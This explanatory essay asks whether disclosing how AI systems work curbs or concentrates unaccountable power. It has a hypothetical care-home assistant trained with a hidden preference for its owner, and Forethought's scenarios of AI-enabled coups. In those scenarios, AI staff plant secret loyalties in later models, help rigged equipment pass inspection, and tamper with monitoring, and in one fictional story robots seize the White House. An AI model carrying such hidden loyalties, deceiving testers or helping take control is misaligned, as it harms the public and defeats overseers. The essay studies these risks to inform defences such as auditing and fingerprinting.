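# Transparency and power concentration: does disclosing how AI systems work reduce or increase unaccountable control?

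## What can be disclosed about an AI system, and to whom

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a model, which a company has trained on large amounts of text and other data, and the software through which people use the model. The company decides how the system behaves, and usually also how much outsiders may learn about why it behaves that way. Transparency means giving outsiders some of that knowledge, and people disagree about how it affects power. Advocates see it as a check on companies, because a firm that must publish its hidden instructions will find it harder to secretly add ones that serve its own interests. Critics reply that disclosure can help attackers and speed up the race between developers, or that it mostly benefits the companies that own the chips and platforms on which models run.

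*Unaccountable control* is power over others, exercised through an AI system, that those affected cannot see, contest or reverse. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), users, insurers, investors and policymakers are now in much this position, because they bear the consequences of the most capable systems but can do little to scrutinise or contest the results.

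Part of that control rests on *epistemic power*, which comes from knowing how a system works and deciding what others may know about it. In *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, a memorandum for the Finnish fund Sitra, Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026) trace this power to control of computing capacity and data, strong market positions and close knowledge of customers, as well as technical expertise. In *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Keith Harris argues that one party dominates another epistemically when it can control the other's evidence and the other cannot do the same in return, even if it never exercises that control. On that view, a developer that voluntarily publishes everything still holds this power, because it can stop publishing at any time.

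### The parts of a system

An AI system's *internals* are the various things that produce its answers. The central part is the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who opens the weights file sees a very long list of numbers and can't read a policy or motive from it. The file is valuable because whoever holds it can run the model and experiment on it. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes while answering a particular question. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that researchers who can read activations can look for patterns associated with lying or honesty.

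Training data and code show what a model could have learned and what its developer removed before training. Even a list of excluded topics helps people test a model for dangerous abilities, and a breakdown of the data by subject helps more.

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator places before every conversation. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), operators use it to give the model a persona, set limits, fix the format of answers and explain the tools it may use. Reading the prompt shows what the operator told the model to do, which can settle questions that testing leaves open. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that when a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the prompt may show whether it lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that most providers keep their prompts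 confidential, and that some have published them only after public pressure. A provider can rewrite a prompt within hours, so a published copy is good evidence only while it matches the one in use.

An *output filter* is a separate program that checks a model's answer and may block or replace it before the user sees it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, warn that a chat interface can hide such filters and so mislead people about the underlying model. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, asked the app for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and it refused to answer. Jasser tested only the app, not the weights, so could not tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

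Developers also write documents about their models. A *behaviour specification* describes how the developer intends a model to behave, and a *system card* reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Readers can use a specification to compare the firm's conduct with what it has promised, but they need other evidence to find out whether the model behaves as specified.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

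What people can learn about an AI system depends on what kind of access they have to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the terms that most later work uses. *Black-box access*, which every chatbot user has, means only being able to send a model inputs and read its outputs. *White-box access* means being able to read and alter the model's weights and activations, including by training it further to look for dormant abilities. *Grey-box access* covers the many arrangements in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. *Outside-the-box access* means being able to see the data, code, documents and internal tests that show how a system was made and deployed. It is separate from the other three rather than a level above them, so an auditor who has every training document still cannot test the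 model without being able to query it.

Casper and colleagues also describe what they call *de facto* white-box access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and runs whatever experiments the auditor requests. The auditor can use every technique they list for studying a model's inner workings except copying the weights. This arrangement only partly protects the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders reconstructed parts of a model from the signals such access exposes, though they judge that controlled interfaces and on-site work reduce the risk.

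Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access, which lets auditors query a system without seeing its internals, as the minimum and often the best starting point. It costs little, the same test works on differently built systems, and nobody can dispute that the answers came from the system under test. They concede that it cannot reveal what the developers intended. Casper and colleagues put more weight on what black-box testers miss. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers must guess where to look, and they are bad at finding a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The two positions are closer than they appear, since queries will often be enough when the developer is honest and the worry is careless error, but are much weaker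 against someone who has hidden something on purpose.

### The possible audiences

A developer can disclose the same information to everyone, to its customers, to auditors of its choosing, to governments, or to no one beyond its own staff. Hantula and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers of advanced models to inform public authorities and the firms that build services on those models, while ordinary citizens get little more than a summary of the training data.

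Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the organisation, external auditors, whom it hires, and third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. The distinction matters because a developer that grants access by private contract can influence when the audit happens, what it covers and what the auditor may publish. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless think that publishing information to everyone cannot replace auditing, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that auditors give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and that the public receive a redacted version.

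### Open weights and open source

The best-known form of public disclosure is the release of *open weights*, which anyone may download and run, usually without the data and code needed to rebuild the model. Companies often describe such models as open source, which is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, says the developer of an open-source AI system must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that developers may withhold data the law prevents them from sharing, such as medical records, but must then describe it in detail.

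Very few well-known models come close to this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data information that the definition requires. Mozilla also cites a fuller release, from a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model, and Jasser adds a handful of others, including the Allen Institute's OLMo.

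Another of Jasser's tests shows what the missing data would add. Asked to build an educational app about the major protests in history, Kimi K3 covered the English Peasants' Revolt, Gandhi's Salt March, the Arab Spring and Black Lives Matter, but nothing from China. Jasser argues that no amount of inspecting weights can expose a worldview shaped by selective data. This slightly overstates the problem, because the gap was visible in the output of a single, unrepeated test. But the output does not reveal the cause. Chinese protests may have been absent from the source material, someone may have removed them, or later training may have taught the model to avoid them. Only the data and training records could show which of these happened.

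### Informing people and handing over the model

Disclosure can inform people about an AI system, and it can also give them the system's capability to use as they please. Publishing a system prompt does almost only the first. Someone who reads a commercial chatbot's prompt knows more about the chatbot but still has to go through the company to use it. The same is true of a behaviour specification. Releasing weights does both. Researchers can study the model without asking permission, and anyone can run it with its safeguards removed. Solaiman and colleagues note that developers cannot monitor a model that others run on their own machines and have little power to withdraw it after release.

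Disclosing other items carries both benefits and risks. The exact thresholds of a safety filter help auditors and attackers alike find its gaps. A detailed account of how a firm selected its training data lets outsiders look for bias, but it also lets a rival with enough computing power imitate the product. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosures to evaluators from minimal to comprehensive, largely by how much damage a leak would do. They put the system prompt and the specification in the lowest grade, and direct access to filters and full data pipelines in the highest.

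Recipients of a model's weights also need hardware that can run it. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Meta's largest open model at reduced precision took eight specialised chips costing at least $200,000 in total. Hardware has since become less of a barrier. By September 2026, Mozilla reported that there were open models that could run on a single chip and score 23 points below the top of a leading capability index, and others that could run on a single server and score ten points below it. A university department or a criminal group can afford the chip. Most people affected by a model will never run one themselves, so releasing the weights helps them mainly if someone else examines the model on their behalf.

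### An invented case

Suppose a firm's AI assistant gives advice on everyday matters, including choosing a care home for an elderly parent, and the firm's owner also owns a chain of care homes. When one of the owner's homes and a competitor's suit a family equally well, the assistant recommends the owner's 56 times in 100. The firm trained this preference into the model's weights and told nobody. Researchers call such a preference a *secret loyalty*, and the person it serves, here the owner, its *principal*.

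A family that asks the assistant only once won't notice a bias toward its owner's care homes, but a journalist with black-box access could test for one. The journalist could invent 1,000 families, offer each a pair of homes matched on price, distance and inspection record, and randomly assign the owner's brand to one home in each pair. An unbiased assistant would choose the owner's home about 500 times, and would choose it 560 or more times by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such trials. Cen and Alur recommend treating audits as statistical tests of this kind, which presume that the system is fair and place the burden of proof on whoever doubts it. The journalist would still have to think of asking about care homes, and the firm could reply that the chain may simply have more good reviews online and that the model picked up the preference without anyone intending it.

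Each further disclosure changes what a reader could establish.

| Item disclosed | Could a reader detect the bias? | Could a reader prove intent? | Could a reader copy the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Yes, with many matched questions | No | No |
| Behaviour specification | Not from the document alone | No, but a promise of impartiality makes the skew a breach | No |
| System prompt | No, since the firm used training instead | No | No |
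| Output filter | No; it only rules out the filter as the cause | No | No, though evading the filter becomes easier |
| Training data and code | Yes, if the files include the examples that taught the preference | Yes, and this is the best evidence available | No, though a well-funded rival could build something similar |
| Activations, on the firm's servers | More likely than from answers alone | Partly: they may link the preference to ownership | Not without reverse engineering |
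| Weights | As with activations, and without the firm watching | Partly, for the same reason | Yes |

If the owner had put the instruction in the system prompt, publishing the prompt would have both revealed and proved the scheme. An owner with something to hide therefore has a reason to train the behavior into the model and publish a prompt that doesn't mention it.

Whether disclosure stops the bias depends more on who receives it than on what it contains. The public can complain or go elsewhere but cannot change the service. A business customer can cancel its contract. A regulator can order the firm to retrain the model if the law allows it, but if it keeps its findings private, past customers won't know they got bad advice. The engineers who did the training need no disclosure. They can refuse to do the training or report it, at some risk to their jobs, and those with access to the servers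 could also steal the model's weights.

Hired auditors working at the level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues recommend as a baseline take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the next level, they rely mainly on direct evidence but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only at the third level would they catch most concealment, and Brundage and colleagues judge that level very difficult to achieve today. If an auditor did find the preference, the full report would go to the firm's board and executives, which in this case means the owner.

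Publishing the weights would put the model beyond the owner's control and let any laboratory look for its preference for the owner's care homes. But every copy would also carry that preference. If a hospital or local council built its own advice service on the model, the service would steer families towards those homes until somebody found the preference and trained it out.

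## Arguments from political theory: knowledge of a system as a form of power

The owner of the care-home assistant can steer thousands of families, and none of them can object to a preference they do not know about. Many legal scholars, philosophers and AI researchers think such cases show why companies should open their systems to inspection. Few of them set out the whole argument, but its usual steps are these:

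1. Whoever controls a widely used AI system has power over the people who depend on it.
2. People subject to power should be able to contest how others use it.
3. People cannot contest what they cannot see.
4. Therefore, those who control such systems should make the internals visible.

### Do the steps hold?

It is easy to argue that control of an AI system is a form of power, though this is truer of some systems than of others. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) borrows the philosopher Seth Lazar's idea of "automatic authorities", computer systems that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what options they face. A bank's credit model is one, because loan applicants don't choose it and can't avoid it. A chatbot used for recipes hardly qualifies, since the user can switch to another. But chatbots gain this sort of power as people come to rely on them for questions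 about voting or vaccines, and switching protects users only if they can tell that something is wrong.

Whether power must be contestable is less clear when its results are good. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) distinguishes philosophers who judge public decisions by their results from those who care about the procedure, including whether the people affected can understand it and take part. Someone who cared only about results could accept a secret tax-audit system that caught more evaders than human inspectors did. Danaher combines the two views, partly because results alone might justify cruelty to a witness if it made verdicts more accurate. On the combined view, opacity is a drawback to weigh against benefits, and Danaher thinks algorithms are often so beneficial that dismantling them would be wrong.

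*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. It adds that algorithms do not seem to have such obligations as human officials do. This is a problem for objections to rule by algorithm as such. It does less to excuse companies or ministries that use algorithms, because they still have obligations of their own.

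People can contest some decisions without seeing how the system works, so the claim that they cannot contest what they cannot see is too strong. An applicant can appeal against a refused loan without seeing the lender's model, and the journalist in the care-home case could show a bias from the answers alone. But without disclosure, people usually don't know the reason for a result, so they can't tell a mistake from a policy. Danaher thinks that when the state uses a system to coerce citizens, they need to know more than its general purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders. They must be able to examine the factors it relies on, though not every detail.

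Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. People may need to see how power works to contest it, yet still be unable to contest it once they have seen. The premises also don't settle who should see the internals, or whether the harm of showing them outweighs the gain. And they support only disclosure that informs people. A rejected loan applicant doesn't need a copy of the lender's model, so the case for companies releasing weights needs a further argument.

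### Opacity as a choice

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, begins with the idea that people who ask why a bank turned them down want a justification for the decision, which a description of how the system works would not give them. Müller distinguishes three situations in which they might not get one. Under *shallow opacity*, the customer does not know how the system reached its decision, but the bank knows or could find out. Under *standard opacity*, the bank's experts do not know either, as often happens with models that learn patterns from data. Under *deep opacity*, the experts could not find out even with their best efforts.

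Shallow opacity is a decision by the party in power, and an order to disclose can end it. The distinction weakens companies' common defence that nobody fully understands how a large model works. That is true, but a firm can still disclose what it trained the model to do. The owner of the care homes knows exactly why the assistant prefers them, even if no engineer could read the reason from the weights.

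Danaher worries more about systems that even their makers cannot follow. Danaher uses the term *algocracy*, or rule by algorithm, for governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how far people can understand those decisions or take part in them. Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Because very different products sit side by side, workers cannot find anything unless the software plots their route. They know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't check or improve the instructions.

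Public administration could go the same way, one useful system at a time, without anyone deciding that it should. Legislators could remove some obstacles to understanding by changing the rules on trade secrets and official secrecy. They could do much less about models that devise their own rules, or about the layers of older software that many teams build on, because people still could not follow these systems if they were disclosed.

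### The public as principal

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine secrecy that organisations choose. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, who cannot easily check the work, as when a homeowner hires a builder. In their paper, the principal is the public, not the hidden beneficiary of a secret loyalty, and the agents are the organisations that design and run decision systems. Society relies on government offices and certain private firms to make good decisions about people, but all of them have interests of their own.

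These organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game the criteria if they knew them, or that competitors would copy the design. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both can be true. But an organisation hiding a careless or self-serving design would say the same, so the claim alone doesn't show that secrecy is justified. They suggest first disclosing information that is of little use to cheats and competitors, namely how often the system errs, in which direction and for which groups. A suspicious pattern would create a legal presumption in favour of further disclosure. The organisation would then have to justify the pattern or disclose more details, in some cases only to a limited audience.

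Suppose a lender's model refuses 20 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, but approves only 2 of every 100 who would default. Defaults cost the lender money, while wrongful refusals mostly harm the applicants. This imbalance would give a regulator grounds to question the lender. The lender may have put its own interests first, or it may have been reasonably cautious, since one default can wipe out the profit on many good loans.

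The method depends on knowing which decisions were mistakes, and a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A secret loyalty can be harder to catch. When two care homes suit a family equally well, neither recommendation is an error, so the assistant's error rates would look perfect. Cofone and Strandburg also want to compare outcomes across social groups. The same comparison across care-home owners would reveal the 56 in 100, if somebody thought to sort the recommendations by owner.

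### Wide scrutiny as error correction

Another argument for openness holds even if everyone involved means well. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful. But Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "good intentions are not a governance system". Medicine and aviation progressed because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes, and a few closed laboratories give far fewer people that chance. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed it had the right to decide when it adopted a policy of silently degrading some answers, which it reversed after criticism.

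Aviation accident investigators publish what went wrong, but aircraft makers do not publish their complete designs. Aviation is therefore a precedent for reporting failures and giving investigators access, but a weak one for disclosing everything to everyone. Konwinski also stops short of demanding unconditional openness, and proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public funders would give independent scientists computing power and access to leading models. The commons would have less money than the largest laboratories.

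The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models along with the weights. According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), researchers at Arb Research and several universities used this material to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models appear to improve more than they have. A group at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in clinical uses and checked whether a model's supposed knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on.

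Outsiders with only the weights could not have traced the copied test questions to the training data. But Ai2 wanted people to find faults, and a company with something to hide would release different things. Successful scrutiny of the most open developers is therefore weak evidence of how well scrutiny would work on a developer that resists it.

### Howard's warning about closing models for safety

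A 2023 white paper, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google, proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their development. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, thought this would make society less safe. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for some harm. He concludes that regulators who insist on guaranteed safety must keep the model itself out of public hands and let people use only a restricted service.

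A few companies would still have the full model. Their staff could retrain it, study its activations and use it to build better models, so the companies would extend their lead and know more about the model than the governments trying to regulate them. Thieves could still copy the weights, and rich organisations could train their own models. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open-source models. He argues that most people mean no harm and could use powerful models to help defend everyone else.

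This argument calls for sharing capability as well as information, so publishing system prompts or audit reports would not satisfy it. It depends on whether defenders gain as much as attackers from the same model. Howard expects them to, largely because they outnumber attackers. Having more defenders does help with finding and repairing software flaws, but it helps less where one attacker can do damage that thousands of defenders cannot undo, as with a dangerous pathogen.

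Parts of the essay are also out of date. Howard put the price of training a leading model at about $100 million, which any large company could afford, but Konwinski now puts the full cost in the billions. Power may therefore concentrate even without licensing. Open weights may also do less to prevent this if the owners of computing power stay in control, as Widder, Whittaker and West argue they do with "open" AI. Howard's advice not to rush rested partly on a forecast of less than a 1% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2043, and progress since then has made that figure hard to defend.

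### Seeing, understanding and changing

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* describes ten limitations of transparency. Several help explain why people who can see how a system works may still be unable to contest it. They may not understand what they find. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the company's engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say precisely what had gone wrong. A company can also bury the important record among thousands of trivial ones. People who do understand a wrong may be unable to stop it, because shame works only on those who are vulnerable to exposure. The data-broker industry, for example, has so far withstood calls for transparency. When abuses continue after everyone knows about them, the public may become more cynical.

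Ananny and Crawford grant that outsiders may need a system's code to hold anyone accountable, and they want those outsiders to study the people and institutions around the code as well. Their criticism refutes the idea that transparency is enough for accountability, but it doesn't show that transparency is unnecessary, and they do not conclude that secrecy is better.

A good reply to the point about understanding is that people can often contest a decision without knowing fully how the system works. In the care-home case, the training files could prove intent even if nobody could explain how the weights encode the preference.

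The point about power is harder to answer. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that accountability requires a critical audience. But even an attentive audience needs a court, a regulator or a rival product to turn to, and disclosure does not create any of them.

### Disclosure in place of reform

Companies may even promote transparency because it changes so little. *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age* (Zalnieriute, 2021) examines initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook. Zalnieriute uses "transparency-washing" to mean focusing on disclosure to draw attention away from how much power the companies have and what they do with it.

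Zalnieriute extends the criticism to governments in a later chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*. She blames too much faith in procedural safeguards for the failure to tackle abuses such as Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically issued unlawful debt demands to welfare recipients, and COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict reoffending.

The care-home firm could engage in transparency-washing by publishing a long annual report on its training data while the law still let it favour its owner's businesses. It could even disclose that preference in the report without having to end it. A rule against the preference would do more for families, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it without some way to look inside the system. Zalnieriute's criticism therefore applies to disclosure that replaces obligations, not to disclosure that helps to enforce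 them. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company must act if the information it discloses is damning; if it need not, the accusation of transparency-washing is probably fair.

### A new elite of experts

Most people will never read a model's activations, so they would depend on specialists to interpret them. Danaher fears that one unaccountable group would then replace another. Political philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable *epistocracy*. Judges reviewing an automated decision would need experts to explain it, and Danaher doubts the judges would have the confidence to challenge the explanation.

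This dependence already exists in research on models' inner workings. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller (2026) argues that the deepest studies require access developers seldom give outsiders, so the companies that sell the models also write the most authoritative accounts of them. Moller points out that Anthropic's page about patterns resembling emotions in one of its Claude models has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Without accusing the researchers of inventing anything, Moller worries that a good explanation makes a system seem trustworthy, even though explaining how a decision came about doesn't show that it was right or that anyone should have used the system at all.

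Moller's complaint is a reason to widen access. If several independent laboratories can examine the same weights, none of them controls what the others see, and one can expose another's mistakes. The laboratories would still be an elite, but they would lack the control over other people's evidence that Harris calls epistemic domination. People already rely on doctors and accountants in much this way. Danaher regards such reliance as a compromise that society should escape if it can and warns that the gap between experts and citizens may grow.

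Danaher also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant to interpret the systems that govern them, but doubts that it would help. People would have to trust whoever built the assistant, and might defer to it without understanding those systems any better. Assistants have improved a great deal since 2016, and a current one can summarise a long technical disclosure in minutes. But many people get their assistant from the companies they would want it to examine. An assistant running on open weights would avoid that dependence, though its developer could still have trained it to serve someone else's interests.

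### A say in the rules

Danaher's standard of legitimacy requires participation as well as comprehension, and disclosure provides only comprehension. Even if honest experts explained a benefits agency's system to everyone in plain language, a claimant would have no choice about whether the agency used it.

Abiri's proposal tries to supply the missing part. It builds on *constitutional AI*, a method in which Anthropic writes a list of principles, or constitution, and trains a model to revise its answers to fit them. Abiri grants that people can learn the general rules from the published constitution, even if it doesn't explain particular decisions. But because the company wrote the rules, they lack the authority of laws that citizens helped make. Abiri compares the constitution to Facebook's Oversight Board, which looks like a court but takes its authority from the company rather than from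 the people it affects.

Under Abiri's plan, a government would educate the public about the issues and gather proposals through hearings and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then draft a constitution in private, so that they could bargain frankly, and the public or an elected body would vote on it. Developers would have to train every sufficiently large or capable model on the approved text, and independent auditors would check the models. AI courts would hear complaints, for example that a lending model wrongly refused qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, and their published rulings would be used to train later models.

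The plan would let people act on what they learn. Voters could adopt a rule that no assistant may favour its owner's businesses, and a family could sue if one did. Abiri acknowledges several obstacles. Companies that operate in many countries may resist training a model for each one, and smaller states may be unable to make them. American courts might also treat a compulsory constitution as forced speech. Individual decisions would still be hard to explain, and the plan depends on constitutional AI working as its developers say it does.

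The care-home firm could exploit that last assumption by training its assistant on the public's constitution and then adding a secret loyalty to its owner. Abiri observes that people accept such principles because they believe the principles make decisions fairer, whether or not they do. The approved text might therefore even help to hide the loyalty. A public constitution would still need inspectors who could tell whether a model followed it.

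### What the arguments leave to evidence

The case for disclosure depends on two questions that political theory cannot answer. The first is whether people who inspect a model can find control that someone has deliberately hidden in it. If skilled auditors with full access usually fail, openness will mainly help honest developers correct their mistakes, while dishonest ones gain a reputation for candour. The second is whether exposure leads to correction. Cases where outsiders' findings led a company to change its system, or a regulator to force a change, would support the accountability argument. If companies change little after disclosure, Ananny and Crawford's doubts will look justified.

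## Scenario studies: how a few people could gain control through AI, and what secrecy adds

The care-home assistant's hidden preference does limited harm, because the assistant only gives advice. The same kind of preference would matter far more in a model that ran a ministry or flew armed drones. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so researchers have no cases to study. Instead they write scenarios that trace, step by step, how it could happen.

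A scenario can show that a route to control is possible, what it depends on and where a safeguard might block it, but not how often such things happen. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break AI catastrophes into steps and decline to estimate a probability. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. Proof that a model can deceive its testers, for example, would not show that an army would buy it.

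Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance of happening. But with four independent scenarios at those odds, the chance that at least one happens is about 12%, and a defence that blocks one leaves the others open.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the danger these studies examine. AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This is close to unaccountable control on the largest scale, but it could persist even if people knew exactly who ruled them.

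### Cooperation as a check on power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how a few people could gain control through AI. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, civil servants to carry out their orders and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

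AI could replace these people with systems that obey one person. The study concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, well beyond any system available when the study came out. If such AI ran as efficiently as a human brain, a company could probably afford millions or billions of copies by 2030. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, a later article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Someone with an AI workforce could attempt a project on that scale without persuading so many people that it was acceptable.

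Anyone whose help a plot needs can refuse, and can also warn a journalist or a court. A general who planned a coup with 5,000 soldiers would have to trust all 5,000 to keep quiet. If machines replaced the soldiers, only a handful of people might know about the plan. Some of this automation has already happened inside AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Engineers who direct such work can still object to it, but they have written less of the code they would need to check.

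### Loyal staff, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, which could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, because managers argue that further ethical limits would hurt productivity. The AI engineer will then help plant a secret loyalty in the next model if told to, unless a law forbids it. In another scenario, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority.

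Publishing the behaviour specifications would expose both gaps. But in a third scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential orders first. The plan goes ahead even though the press protests and officials resign.

Another condition is that AI systems carry secret loyalties. Forethought thinks AI company executives are the most likely to plant them, because they have so much power over how their companies build models. An executive could order obedient AI workers to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of them might eventually help design military equipment. Even if the army inspected the equipment carefully, the company's own AI systems might by then be working to get it through the tests. Inspectors could also fail because their AI tools were weaker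 than the company's, or because the company showed them too little of the model and its training data. Fuller disclosure would solve the access problem but wouldn't give inspectors better tools.

The remaining condition is that a few people have capabilities that everyone else lacks. Rising costs may drive companies out of the race, and a government might merge the remaining ones into a national project. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader could pull further ahead. The leading company may also restrict dangerous models to senior people and replace other staff with AI, leaving fewer people inside it with access. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. This delay matters much more when progress is fast, and outsiders may not know how far behind they are. Forethought noted in April 2025 that companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models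 could do.

One of Forethought's stories combines all three conditions. In 2030 the US government merges the country's leading AI projects under the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, then orders his AI staff to build loyalty to him into every future system. Outside testers don't detect this loyalty because no other organisation has comparable technology, and the armed forces deploy the systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

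Disclosure could have interrupted this story early, because people outside the project would have seen Reeves's order if they had been reading the logs of its AI staff. By the time of the security tests, disclosure could have done much less, since testers might have been unable to interpret the files even if they had them all. Disclosure therefore has to start before one project gets far ahead. The story also assumes that no rival catches up in the meantime, which is one of its less certain steps.

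### What counts as a secret loyalty

A research agenda proposed in 2026 defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody discloses this to its operators, auditors, users or other affected people. The actor could be a state, a company, an executive or any other identifiable party.

The definition excludes a model that has picked up a favourable view of its maker from ordinary training data, because nobody intended it. It also excludes a government system that puts the president first under a published rule, because that loyalty isn't secret.

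An ordinary backdoor has a trigger and a hidden response, but it need not benefit anyone in particular. A vandal could train a model to produce nonsense whenever a message contained a certain word. A secret loyalty always has a beneficiary, but it may have no specific trigger. The agenda classifies loyalties by how broadly the model acts on them and by how far it chooses its own actions. The care-home assistant could have any of four types:

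| When the model acts | It takes a fixed action | It chooses what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a trigger | After a code word, it recommends one particular home | After a code word, it finds a way to help the owner, such as playing down a bad inspection |
| Whenever it sees an opportunity | It leans towards the owner's home whenever two homes suit equally well | It helps the owner however it can, for example by steering a journalist away from a complaint |

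The journalist's test with 1,000 invented families would probably expose a constant bias towards the owner's homes, but it would almost certainly miss a bias triggered by a code word. A model that chooses its own actions is also hard to test, because testers can't list everything they should look for, though it leaves more evidence if it acts often. Researchers have trained narrow secret loyalties into models, and auditors who could only question the models failed to find them. It is still unknown whether current methods can produce broad loyalties.

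Someone who can read a model's activations can look for signs that it treats one person or company differently from comparable ones. But models also contain more information about some companies than others, and an inspector would have to distinguish the effects of that from loyalty. An insider who controls training could also tamper with the monitoring software. The researchers therefore recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get testing tools from someone other than the developer being tested.

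Researchers who study planted loyalties in AI models have to decide how much to publish. Auditors need such models to practise on, but publishing how to make them would help people who want to plant loyalties for real. One possible compromise is to publish what researchers learn about these models without the method for making them.

### Disclosure, shared access and secrecy as remedies

Forethought's proposals include rules against helping with coups, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways to spread power among more people. Many of them involve disclosing information, sharing access to models, or keeping something secure, and each of these approaches has a drawback.

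| Remedy | What Forethought proposes | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report what models can do, who uses them, how much computing power they use, how they should behave and what safeguards exist | Details of the safeguards may help people evade them |
| Shared access | Let staff, auditors, legislators and officials use the most capable models | More people could misuse the models |
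| Secrecy and security | Protect the weights, log internal use and make several people approve risky access | Leaders may cite security as a reason to exclude everyone else |

Forethought would prefer all the disclosed information to be public. Where that would endanger national security or enable misuse, it wants the full version to go to many of the company's employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. Having several recipients matters because a single minister could bury a finding that an opposition legislator would publicise.

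An auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and a history of changes to it. Sharing this material widely conflicts with security, because each auditor who receives it is another person a spy could steal it from.

Some measures avoid the conflict. Forethought suggests that developers take a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training. This is a short code, calculated from the weights, that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one of them. Several organisations can keep copies of the code and compare them with a fresh fingerprint later, without seeing the weights. They have to trust whoever calculates the new fingerprint, and a match shows only that the weights haven't changed since training, so the check can't detect a loyalty that the developer planted during training.

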